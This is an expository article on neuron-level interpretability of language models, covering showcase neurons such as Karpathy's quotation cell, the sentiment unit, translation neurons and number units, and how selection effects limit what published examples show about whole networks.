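# Showcase neurons, selection effects and the turn to polysemanticity in language models

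## What a neuron is and how one comes to be published

A showcase neuron is a single unit of a neural network that researchers select from many units and publish as an example because its behaviour is easy to interpret. In language research, the well-known examples date from 2015 to 2019, when most of the models studied were recurrent networks. They include a memory cell that switches on inside quotation marks and a unit whose value tracks how positive or negative a product review is.

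The measurements of these neurons are real, but what a reader can infer from each one about the hundreds or thousands of unpublished neurons depends on how it was chosen. A selection effect is the error of treating examples chosen for a quality as typical of the population they came from. Avoiding it requires the base rate, which here is the share of all neurons in a model that would pass the same test as the published neuron.

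### Neurons in LSTMs and in transformers

A language model is a network that people train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Much of the early work used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one step at a time and carry a running state forward. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the standard update. Each layer holds two vectors, a memory c and a hidden state h. From the new input and the old hidden state the layer computes three gates, i, f and o, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a vector g of candidate values between −1 and 1. Then:

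cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In each coordinate of c, the forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added. Tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate o sets how much of it the rest of the network receives. While f stays near 1 and i near 0, the coordinate keeps its value, so one number can record that a quotation is open across a couple of hundred characters. This coordinate is a memory cell. "Neuron", "unit" and "cell" all refer to it, or to the matching entry of h. The coloured texts of 2015 show tanh(c), the stored value, regardless of how much the output gate passes on.

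Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such memory cell. They alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer takes a vector x from the residual stream, the running sum of everything earlier layers have produced, and after a normalising step computes:

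a = σ(Ux + b)

m = Da + d

U and D are weight matrices, b and d are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. D, the down-projection, returns the result to the size of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of a. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measures them immediately after the nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same and distinguishes them from the entries of m.

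The number of neurons varies a good deal between models. Karpathy's one-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells. In Pythia, a family of open transformers that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9-billion-parameter model about 524,000.

Some researchers use the word more broadly. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) call any single output dimension of any component a neuron, and note that other writers call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly reserve the word for coordinates in a privileged basis. The narrow sense is the useful one here, because the architecture gives no reason to expect any other single coordinate to mean something.

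### Privileged bases

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats specially. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, don't have one. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now holds something else. The original axes are therefore no more meaningful than any others.

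An elementwise nonlinearity blocks this manoeuvre. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it maps the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first puts it at (√2, 0). ReLU leaves that point unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The layer's output therefore depends on the axes, so training may favour features that lie along them. The same is true of the LSTM, where forgetting, adding and squashing all act on c one coordinate at a time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses elementwise tanh as its example of a function that privileges the standard axes.

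Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that a privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with its coordinates but does not guarantee that they will, and often they don't. Coordinates can also differ in practice when the architecture gives no reason for it. The residual stream should have no special axes, yet some of its coordinates in large transformers reach values up to twenty times those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes. Their remaining suspect was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate, but they did not claim to have proved that it was the cause.

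### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

From here on, a feature means a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not a single neuron stands for it. The field has no agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues add that most humans should be able to recognise the property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues resist that condition because a protein-folding model might represent a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. The disagreement matters in practice because a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs may be responding to one property that the observer has no name for.

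A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. For example, a neuron would be polysemantic if it took values around 9 on chess notation, around 6 on the word "whereas" in contracts, and near zero on everything else. If someone read its top twenty activating examples, the texts on which it reaches its highest values, all twenty would be chess, even if the contracts were far more common in the data. The reader would then record it as a chess neuron.

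Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in the smallest Pythia model while looking for neurons that respond to compound terms. One neuron distinguished "prime factors" almost perfectly from other word pairs containing either word, but over a wider body of text it also fired on many unrelated phrases. When they ran ten billion tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, the neuron fired in the middle of German words beginning with "Schönhe" in sixteen of its top twenty examples. A mathematical label or a German one would have looked well supported to someone who stopped at the evidence for it.

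Researchers described polysemantic units in image models before anyone studied them in transformers. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, illustrate polysemanticity with a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and pictures of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on image classifiers, with helping to popularise the idea.

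Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to more than one feature. Superposition is one proposed explanation, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. If a layer stores features this way, some of its neurons must respond to more than one, because it has more features than neurons.

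Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer could represent no more features than it has neurons and still set them at an angle to the axes, so that each neuron picks up a little of several. Bereska and Gavves list this possibility and another, that noise in training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units, encourages a network to spread one feature over several neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. If the features merely sit at an angle, some rotation of the axes would give each its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this under superposition because there are more features than coordinates.

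### The route to publication

Researchers working on recurrent networks follow much the same steps to get from a trained network to a page of coloured text, and they make a choice at every step. The two cases are Karpathy's cells and the sentiment unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*.

1. Researchers train a model, and they choose what it reads. Karpathy and colleagues took *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel, as opposite ends of a scale from loose to strict structure. Radford and colleagues took 82 million Amazon reviews, expressly because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. The concept they would later find in a single unit had already guided their choice of data.

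2. They run the model over some text and record every unit. Radford and colleagues recorded the final values of all 4,096 units in their network. The choice here is the text, and it limits what anyone can discover, since a neuron's response to legal Latin will never show up in a sample of film reviews.

3. They rank the units or browse them. Large networks have too many for a person to look at each, so, as Sajjad and colleagues describe, people shortlist: they keep units with high or low variance, say, or discard units that never activate. From there the search can go in either of two directions. One can start from a neuron, sort texts by its value and read the top of the list; Kádár and colleagues did this in 2017 with the twenty highest five-word contexts for each neuron, naming the concepts by hand. Or one can start from a concept and rank every neuron by how well it matches. A ranking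 always has a first place, whether or not the winner is any good. Radford and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the recorded values, with a penalty that favours using few units, and noticed one unit when they inspected how much each contributed.

4. Someone picks the unit to show. Karpathy and colleagues printed several, among them a cell that counts down the length of a line and others that respond to quotations, comments and the depth of indentation in code. Sajjad and colleagues list it among the limits of the method that not all neurons are visually interpretable, and a unit without a visible pattern makes a poor illustration.

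5. Someone picks the passage. Radford and colleagues showed their unit on six reviews, which they drew at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" ones. The draw was random but the pool was not.

6. Finally they colour each character by the unit's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1 in Karpathy's figures, and write a caption that says what the unit does. The caption is a choice too, and an easy one to get wrong. Gurnee and colleagues had neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's value over every word in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. A coloured paragraph about hockey players would have looked the same under either caption.

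These choices tend to favor the clearest unit on the clearest text. They are not improper, since nobody can print thousands of units and both papers were open about showing examples.

### What a published neuron may support

A reader who has seen such a figure may take it as evidence for any of four claims, which need different tests:

1. At least one unit of this kind exists in the model.
2. The unit's value tracks the named concept to a measured degree, on a stated kind of text.
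3. The model relies on the unit, so that changing its value changes the model's predictions in the way the concept would lead one to expect.
4. Most units in the model are like it.

In 2015 it was an open question whether ordinary training would produce a cell that tracks quotations. Weights for such a cell were easy to write by hand, but training might never have produced them, especially as Karpathy and colleagues let the learning signal reach back only 100 characters. They found a cell that held its value through a quotation of about 230 characters. The length of the search doesn't affect the claim that such a cell exists, provided the cell's match with quotations is more than a coincidence on one passage.

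The possibility of coincidence bears on the second claim, and one coloured passage cannot rule it out. That takes labelled text with many cases on which the unit could be wrong. Radford and colleagues classified film reviews by setting a threshold on their unit's value, and got 92.30 per cent right. Two useful measures in such tests are precision, the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. Both depend on the counterexamples in the test. Gurnee and colleagues reported a neuron that scored above 0.95 out of 1, on a measure combining the two, as a detector of the titles of scientific papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in a random sample of text that they hardly affected the score.

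A unit can pass that test and still have little effect on the model's output. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish methods that find what a neuron encodes from methods that find whether the output depends on it. The usual test for dependence is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero or to its average and seeing what changes. In a related intervention, Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the model wrote reviews. That shows whether the unit can influence the text, which is not quite the same as whether the model needs it.

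The fourth claim is about the whole population of units, so testing it requires a count over all of them or over a random sample. Karpathy and colleagues claimed in their paper that multiple interpretable cells exist, but they did not make this fourth claim. Radford and colleagues reported one sentiment unit among 4,096, a result equally compatible with every other unit tracking something else just as clearly and with none of them doing so.

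## The view that single neurons carry single concepts

On this view, training tends to give an important property of text its own unit, which researchers can find, read and sometimes use to control the model's output. Neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell, after an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The alternative is a distributed code, in which each property is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Most of the researchers who published showcase neurons claimed only that some properties have their own units. Their evidence improved a good deal between 2015 and 2019, as they moved from looking at text coloured by a unit's activation to switching units off.

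### Memory cells for lines, quotations and brackets

Karpathy (2015) recalls in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* that recurrent networks had a reputation for being hard to train. An LSTM could in principle store a fact about a text for as long as needed, but researchers had mostly studied this ability on toy problems.

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network on 3.3 million characters of *War and Peace* and 6.2 million of Linux code. The networks had one to three layers and came in four sizes. They took their examples from the best LSTM for each text. Besides the cells for line length, quotations, comments and indentation mentioned above, they found cells that switch on inside the brackets after "if" in a program.

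The quotation cell held its value for more than 200 characters, although the learning signal could travel across only 100. No weight change during training can have come directly from a link between characters more than 100 apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to long ones. This is plausible under the update rule, because the cell needs a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 at both the eightieth and the two-hundredth character of a quotation. The forget gate must be very near 1, however. If nothing adds to the stored value, a gate at 0.99 reduces it to a tenth after 230 characters, while a gate at 0.999 preserves 79 per cent of it. Karpathy and colleagues measured the gates on test text and found several cells whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time. That is consistent with long storage, but 0.9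 is too low a threshold to establish it.

They also tested whether the networks' predictions drew on distant text by comparing the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of short character sequences and so cannot use anything more than 20 characters back. The LSTM did clearly better on characters that depend on distant context, such as the line break in *War and Peace*, which comes about every 70 characters. In the Linux code, they looked closely at the closing brace, which ends a block of code and may come hundreds of characters after the opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model when the two braces were within 20 characters of each other. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

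So the networks did use long-range information, and the cells shown in the paper plausibly carried it. Karpathy and colleagues remark that the line-length cell looks well suited to predicting line breaks, but they did not switch it off to see whether those predictions got worse. The cell's role in predicting line breaks is therefore an inference.

### The sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM, which had learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials. The network read text one byte at a time, usually one character in English, and predicted the next byte. It made one pass through 38 billion bytes of reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors, and received no sentiment labels.

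The classifiers that led Radford and colleagues to the sentiment unit were logistic regressions, which did learn from labelled reviews. Their input was a vector h, which holds the network's 4,096 final values after a tanh. Such a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each unit and b is a constant. The penalty that favours using few units was an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wᵢ|, which charges the classifier for the absolute size of its weights. The more common L2 penalty, λ Σwᵢ², charges for their squares.

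The difference between the L1 and L2 penalties drew attention to a single unit. Suppose sentiment were a direction spread evenly over n units. Reading it would take n weights of size 1/√n each. Their squares add up to 1, the same as for one weight of 1 on one unit, so the L2 penalty is the same in both cases. Their absolute values add up to √n, so the L1 penalty is larger for the spread-out direction, 64 times larger if it covers all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues found that L1 worked better than L2 with very few labelled examples. They took this as a clue that most units were irrelevant to the task.

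However, L1 can exaggerate how localised a concept is. When several units carry nearly the same signal, it tends to select one and drop the others, so an L1 classifier might well identify only one sentiment unit in a network that had five. For this reason, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined L1 with L2 when they searched translation networks for neurons.

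The accuracy figures are better evidence. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on the single unit gave the 92.30 per cent accuracy mentioned above, and a classifier with access to all 4,096 units got 92.88 per cent. A strong earlier method that learned from labelled reviews had reached 91.87 per cent, and the best result at the time was 94.09 per cent. The unit's values at the end of each review formed two well-separated humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

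Radford and colleagues concluded that this one number holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. The figures support the slightly weaker conclusion that the other 4,095 units add little to what this one supplies. Those units could still hold copies of the same information, which the comparison of 92.30 with 92.88 cannot rule out. A classifier trained on every unit except this one would show whether they do.

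A classifier also needs few labelled examples to learn a concept that has its own unit, since it only has to find the unit and set a threshold. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a blog post on the same work, reports results on a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews. With the L1 penalty, 11 labelled examples were enough to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the best published system.

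The network did less well on text that differed from the product reviews it was trained on. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22 per cent accuracy, just below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that uses counts of short word sequences. The network's accuracy there levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that a model working byte by byte relies mainly on the last few sentences of a long document. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* later re-tested the network with adversarial examples and also found that its representation depends heavily on how a text ends.

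Radford and colleagues then used the unit to control the network's output, holding it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote reviews. They printed five random samples for each setting. The positive samples include an enthusiastic review of a hammock. The negative ones are more mixed. One calls its product a "great little item" before complaining that it is hard to attach to a crib. They report that every negative sample contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. They suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They give no success rate, so the samples show that the unit strongly influences the output, but not how reliably.

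They called it an open question why sentiment should end up in one unit, but offered two partial answers. Sentiment is useful for predicting what comes next in a review, so representing it accurately improves the network's predictions. And the gates of an LSTM act on each coordinate separately, which may encourage features to line up with the coordinates. OpenAI's blog post went further and described the phenomenon as a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input, although the evidence was one unit in one network.

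### Neurons that separate translation networks have in common

Translation systems were a different kind of test case. At the time, they had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), Shi, Knight and Yuret reported individual neurons that track length, the sort of information a decoder needs to stop in the right place.

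Many searches in this period began with a person's guess. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried to make this guessing more systematic with *LSTMVis*. A user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the stretch. It then searches a large body of text for other places where the same units are on. This is better than looking at one coloured passage because the matches can contradict the guess. But somebody still has to think of the pattern first. Strobelt and colleagues also noted that earlier studies of hidden states had found significant noise as well as some interpretable patterns.

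In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues found a way to search for important neurons without naming a concept in advance. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three for each language, and the other three copied their English input. All were two-layer LSTMs with 500 dimensions, and the search covered the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder.

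Their assumption was that separately trained networks learn the same important properties, so an important neuron should have a close counterpart in another network. They scored neuron i of network m by its highest correlation with any neuron in any other network:

MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|, over all j and all m′ ≠ m

Here x is a neuron's values over the words of a text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The bars remove the sign, because the present tense may produce high values in one network and low values in another.

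A high MaxCorr score means that two training runs each put something similar on a single neuron. This need not happen, because two networks could represent the same information along different directions relative to their neurons. One could then recover the information from all the neurons of a network together, but individual neurons would have no reason to match. Bau and colleagues also tried three other rankings. The first finds a neuron's best match in each of the other networks and scores the neuron by the weakest of these matches. The second tests how well all the neurons of another network can jointly predict the neuron. The third, SVCCA, ranks directions instead of neurons.

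To test whether the top-ranked neurons mattered, the researchers set them to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's output matches a human translation. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50. The three neuron rankings gave similar results, but erasing only the top five directions lowered the score by 15 points. Even in this study, then, removing a few directions did more damage per removal than removing neurons, and those directions need not coincide with any neuron.

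Bau and colleagues also published a catalogue of the 20 neurons that MaxCorr ranked highest in an English–Spanish network, with a comment on each. This is more informative than a single showcase neuron because the ranking determined the entries. Four neurons track position in the sentence, and for the clearest of these, position accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in the neuron's value. Three are marked "Unknown". The other thirteen have linguistic labels, such as conjunctions, plural nouns, adjectives, dates and the gender of the Spanish noun. These labels are based largely on inspecting the neurons' activity, and the scores given for some of them vary widely. The plural-noun neuron has an F1 of 0.87, the adjective neuron 0.56 and the date neuron 0.39.

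F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Bau and colleagues calculated it with a simple statistical classifier that used only one neuron's value. Their parenthesis neurons, which respond to words inside brackets or quotation marks, are the closest match to Karpathy's quotation cell. The best such neuron in each of the 15 translation networks scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with a median of 0.60. In 13 networks, it scored well above the second-best neuron. In the other two, one French and one Arabic, the top two neurons had almost the same score, under 0.4.

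The parenthesis neuron therefore appeared in most runs but not all, and it was a mediocre detector. If precision and recall are both 0.6, four in ten of the words the classifier marks as bracketed are outside the brackets, and it misses four in ten of the words inside. Bau and colleagues print a coloured passage that looks much cleaner than this, with a neuron red inside the brackets and blue outside.

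Tense gives the best evidence that neurons recur because they are useful. One neuron in an English–Arabic network takes positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense ones. It handles irregular forms such as "held", so it does not rely on the ending "-ed" alone, but it also responds weakly to nouns that end in "s", such as "videos". Its F1 score was 0.56. The neurons that matched it most closely in the other translation networks all ranked in the top five for tense in their own networks, and 9 of the 15 translation networks had their best tense neuron in this group. The strongest correlations, in absolute value, were 0.69 for French and 0.66 for Arabic, while none exceeded 0.33 in the networks that only copied English. Copying requires little information about tense, and Bau and colleagues conclude that the property emerges only in networks that translate.

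They then tried to change translations by changing neurons. For a chosen word, they set a neuron to a value calculated from its average activation over words of each kind, such as past-tense and present-tense, and adjusted the size of the change. They counted a change as successful if the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property. Changing a single neuron turned past into present in 67 per cent of cases and present into past in 49 per cent. In most of the failures, the translated word had no tense at all. At the best setting, overall translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points.

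Grammatical number and gender were harder to control than tense. The success rate was 37 per cent with the five best neurons for number and 21 per cent with the five best for gender, and using more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network distributes these properties more widely than tense. They also print several examples in which the control works, and say that they picked them. In one, the strongest settings turn "the interested parties" into nonsense that still has the intended grammatical number.

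### Which properties get their own neurons

Dalvi and colleagues, whose team shared members with Bau's, asked how localised different properties are. They studied translation networks with 2,000 encoder neurons each, and LSTM language models. For each property, they trained a classifier on all the neurons and listed those with the largest weights until the list accounted for a quarter of the total weight.

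The lists were generally shorter for small, closed sets of words than for open-ended categories. A couple of neurons were enough for the months of the year, and fewer than ten for the full stop or for question adverbs such as "where". Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen.

Some of the individual neurons appear to match a single concept closely. Dalvi and colleagues list the ten words that most activate a month neuron, and nine are months, but the sixth is "presidential". The list for a negation neuron includes "no", "not" and "none", but ends with "whether" and "appeal". The odd words could be noise or signs of a second function, and ten words are too few to decide.

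Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by correlation across networks, as Bau's team had. Erasing the top 50 of the 2,000 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. When they ranked neurons by statistics from a single network, such as high variance, less than 10 per cent of the new top 50 matched the first top 50, and erasing them did less damage. Researchers who use variance to decide which units to look at may miss most of the neurons the network depends on.

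In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the part of speech of English words from a selected tenth of the neurons in a translation network. Accuracy was 89.1 per cent with the top-ranked tenth and 80.6 per cent with the bottom-ranked tenth, compared with 93.5 per cent with all the neurons. The information is concentrated in some neurons, but a good deal of it is available from those ranked last. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that networks contain both focused neurons and distributed groups, in proportions that depend on the property.

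### Two units for grammatical number

The most thorough case for single neurons came from a study of subject–verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", even though the plural "cars" comes just before it. To get this right, a language model has to store whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads the words in between.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They wrote templates for seven kinds of sentence and generated 600 examples for each combination of singular and plural nouns. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Then they set each of the 1,300 units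 to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests.

Two units had an exceptional effect. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs in the hardest cases and on a set of natural sentences. In the hardest cases, a name or a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb.

| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
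|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| "The boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2 | little change | 54.0 |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2 | 63.7 | little change |
| "The boys near Pat greet" | 68.9 | 39.9 | little change |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | little change |

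"Little change" means a fall of less than 10. The last row shows that the choice of test data can hide what a unit does. Unit 988 looks unimportant on natural sentences, which mix easy and hard cases, and its role is visible only on the purpose-built sentences.

Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the units work, in terms of the gates described earlier. When a singular subject arrives, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the forget gate clears the old content. After that the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate closes, so the unit keeps its value through the word "cars". The output gate opens in time for the verb. The unit's connections to the output layer have one sign for singular verb forms and the opposite sign for plural ones, so its value raises the probability of the right form. Unit 776 is a mirror image for plural subjects. The one exception is that the input gate stays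 slightly open for one word after the subject, which Lakretz and colleagues speculate helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

Some part of the network has to set these gates at the right moments. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on all the units together to predict how many phrases are open at each word, then examined the units with unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its connections to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which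 preserves the stored number. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans (2020)*, a follow-up on people as well as networks, builds on this account.

The same study describes a distributed code that works alongside the two units. In the easiest sentences, with nothing between subject and verb or only "probably" or "most probably", erasing any single unit did little harm. With "openly and deliberately" in between, erasing the relevant one of the two units already cut accuracy from about 99 to about 80 per cent. After excluding units 776 and 988, Lakretz and colleagues could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network, but only until the next noun overwrote it. They identified ten of these short-range units, and erasing all ten did significantly more damage in the easiest sentences than erasing random sets of ten. The short-range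 units may have interfered when the network chose the wrong verb, because the long-range units nearly always held the right number even then. The other syntax units had no easily interpretable activity, so three of the network's 1,300 units form the readable part of the circuit.

### Why the view was reasonable

Units with these functions recur when researchers retrain a network, which suggests that they are not accidents of the random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held in networks with other starting weights and other settings, and Bau and colleagues found a distinct parenthesis neuron in 13 of 15 networks. Such repetition would be hard to explain if features generally lay at arbitrary angles to the axes. The sentiment unit comes from a single network, so it could still be an accident of that network's starting weights.

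The better searches also did not depend on what a person happened to notice. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit and judged each by its effect on the model's predictions. With 600 sentences in each condition, chance alone moves a score by about 2 percentage points. In the table, scores on the generated sentences fall by 29 to 44 points, so these drops can't be just the luckiest results among 1,300 tests.

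Interventions added a third kind of support. Changing a neuron's value turned past tense into present two times out of three, which would not happen if the neuron merely correlated with tense. The same method gave weaker results for number and gender, which makes it less likely that the method would succeed regardless of what it was applied to.

The best single units track whether a quotation is open, whether the subject is singular and whether a review is favourable. An LSTM has to carry each of these simple facts across many steps, and a memory cell is a convenient place to keep one value for a long time, which may explain why single units track them so well. Grammatical number fits this explanation well, since the network Lakretz and colleagues studied concentrated it in two units for long distances and spread it over more units for short ones. No study here tested the explanation directly.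 If it is right, single-concept neurons should be less common in transformers, where attention can fetch the subject's number from its original position when the model reaches the verb. Bau and Dalvi both left transformers to future work.

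## The view that published neurons were the best of a large search

One can accept every measurement in the previous section and still doubt that they are good evidence about the rest of the network. Researchers looked through hundreds or thousands of units and published the clearest. On this view, readers saw the best examples but no typical ones, and the examples were clear as much because the search was large as because of the nature of the network.

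### The 5 per cent estimate

The best evidence for this view comes from Karpathy's blog post of 21 May 2015, which shows four neurons from a network trained on Wikipedia. One is active inside web addresses, and another is active inside the double square brackets that mark links in Wikipedia's source text. A third changes steadily between the opening and closing brackets, and the fourth switches off sharply after the first "w" of "www". Karpathy calls the coloured neuron "randomly chosen", but he then introduces the four as ones he "found and thought were interesting or interpretable", and adds that many others aren't. He also calls some of his readings slightly hand-wavy, because the network's state is largely a distributed representation. Just before discussing the quotation cell, he estimates that about 5 per cent of the cells have learned something interpretable, and says that a large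 portion do nothing interpretable.

Karpathy does not say which network the 5 per cent refers to, how many cells he looked at or what a cell had to do to count. In the later paper's largest LSTMs, which had three layers of 512 cells, 5 per cent would be about 77 of the 1,536 cells. The figure is one person's impression, though he had looked at a lot of cells.

The paper followed in June. In it, Karpathy and colleagues state that multiple interpretable cells exist, and their figure caption describes the cells shown as several examples. They do not say what share of all the cells were interpretable. They did not need that share to show that training can produce such cells, but someone who read only the paper could not tell whether the cells left out were mostly clear or mostly unreadable.

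Later researchers mostly cited the paper, which gave no number, but some repeated the caveat in words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, mention the quotation cell and add that most coordinates of the memory are harder to interpret. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write that other units do not seem to represent any meaning, and complain that earlier visualisations select a few units that may be easy to interpret. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) says of earlier visualisations in general that some units appear meaningful but most have no clear interpretation.

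Other papers mention only the cells with a clear interpretation. Radford and colleagues cite the units for line position and quotations, and describe their own sentiment unit as in many ways a scaled-up example of the same thing. Bau and colleagues write that language models learn specific neurons for brackets, sentiment and length. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) credits visualisation with identifying cells that detect syntax and meaning. Strobelt and colleagues at least refer to "selected cells". One of their examples, the start of a URL, is also illustrated in Karpathy's blog post, so they may well have seen the estimate there.

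None of these seven papers repeats the 5 per cent figure where it discusses the cells. The three that kept the caveat had a reason to raise it, since each offered a way to study a network whose units people could not read one by one. Seven papers are too few to read much into this. The figure was in the blog post but was already missing from the paper that followed.

A second estimate comes from Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on 7 million characters of Wikipedia, citing Karpathy's post for a description of the model. For each unit, they recorded the five inputs that produced the strongest activation, positive or negative. They judged by eye that about 40 of the 256 units (16 per cent) had a meaningful pattern. From those 40, they selected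 "three of the more interesting units" to print: one for closing punctuation, one that peaks where a suffix such as "-ation" is likely to follow, and one for the ends of words.

The 16 per cent figure is hardly comparable with Karpathy's, which is a third as large, because the models and judges differ. It is also probably too high if "clear" means having a single meaning, since five inputs out of several million cannot reveal a unit's second function. The imaginary chess neuron described earlier, which also responds weakly to contracts, would be judged clear.

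The unit for word endings also shows that a plausible caption is weak evidence of what a unit does. The unit peaks after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", which is consistent with predicting a space. But over the whole training set, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found a correlation of only 0.08 between the unit's value and the probability that the model gave to a space. They prefer the explanation that the unit signals the end of a familiar string.

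### Four chosen cells out of a thousand

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and an author publishes a figure showing four clear ones. The author has 50 to choose from if 5 per cent of the neurons are clear, and 950 if 95 per cent are. Either is enough to fill the figure, so the figure is equally likely under both rates and gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It shows only that at least four of the 1,000 neurons are clear.

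A random draw is different. If 50 of the 1,000 cells are clear, the probability that four cells drawn at random are all clear is

(50/1000) × (49/999) × (48/998) × (47/997) ≈ 0.000006

and if 950 are clear, it is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × (947/997) ≈ 0.81

Four clear cells from a random draw would be about 146,000 times more probable under the higher rate than the lower. So the four coloured texts could be very strong evidence about the rate or no evidence at all, depending on how the author chose the cells.

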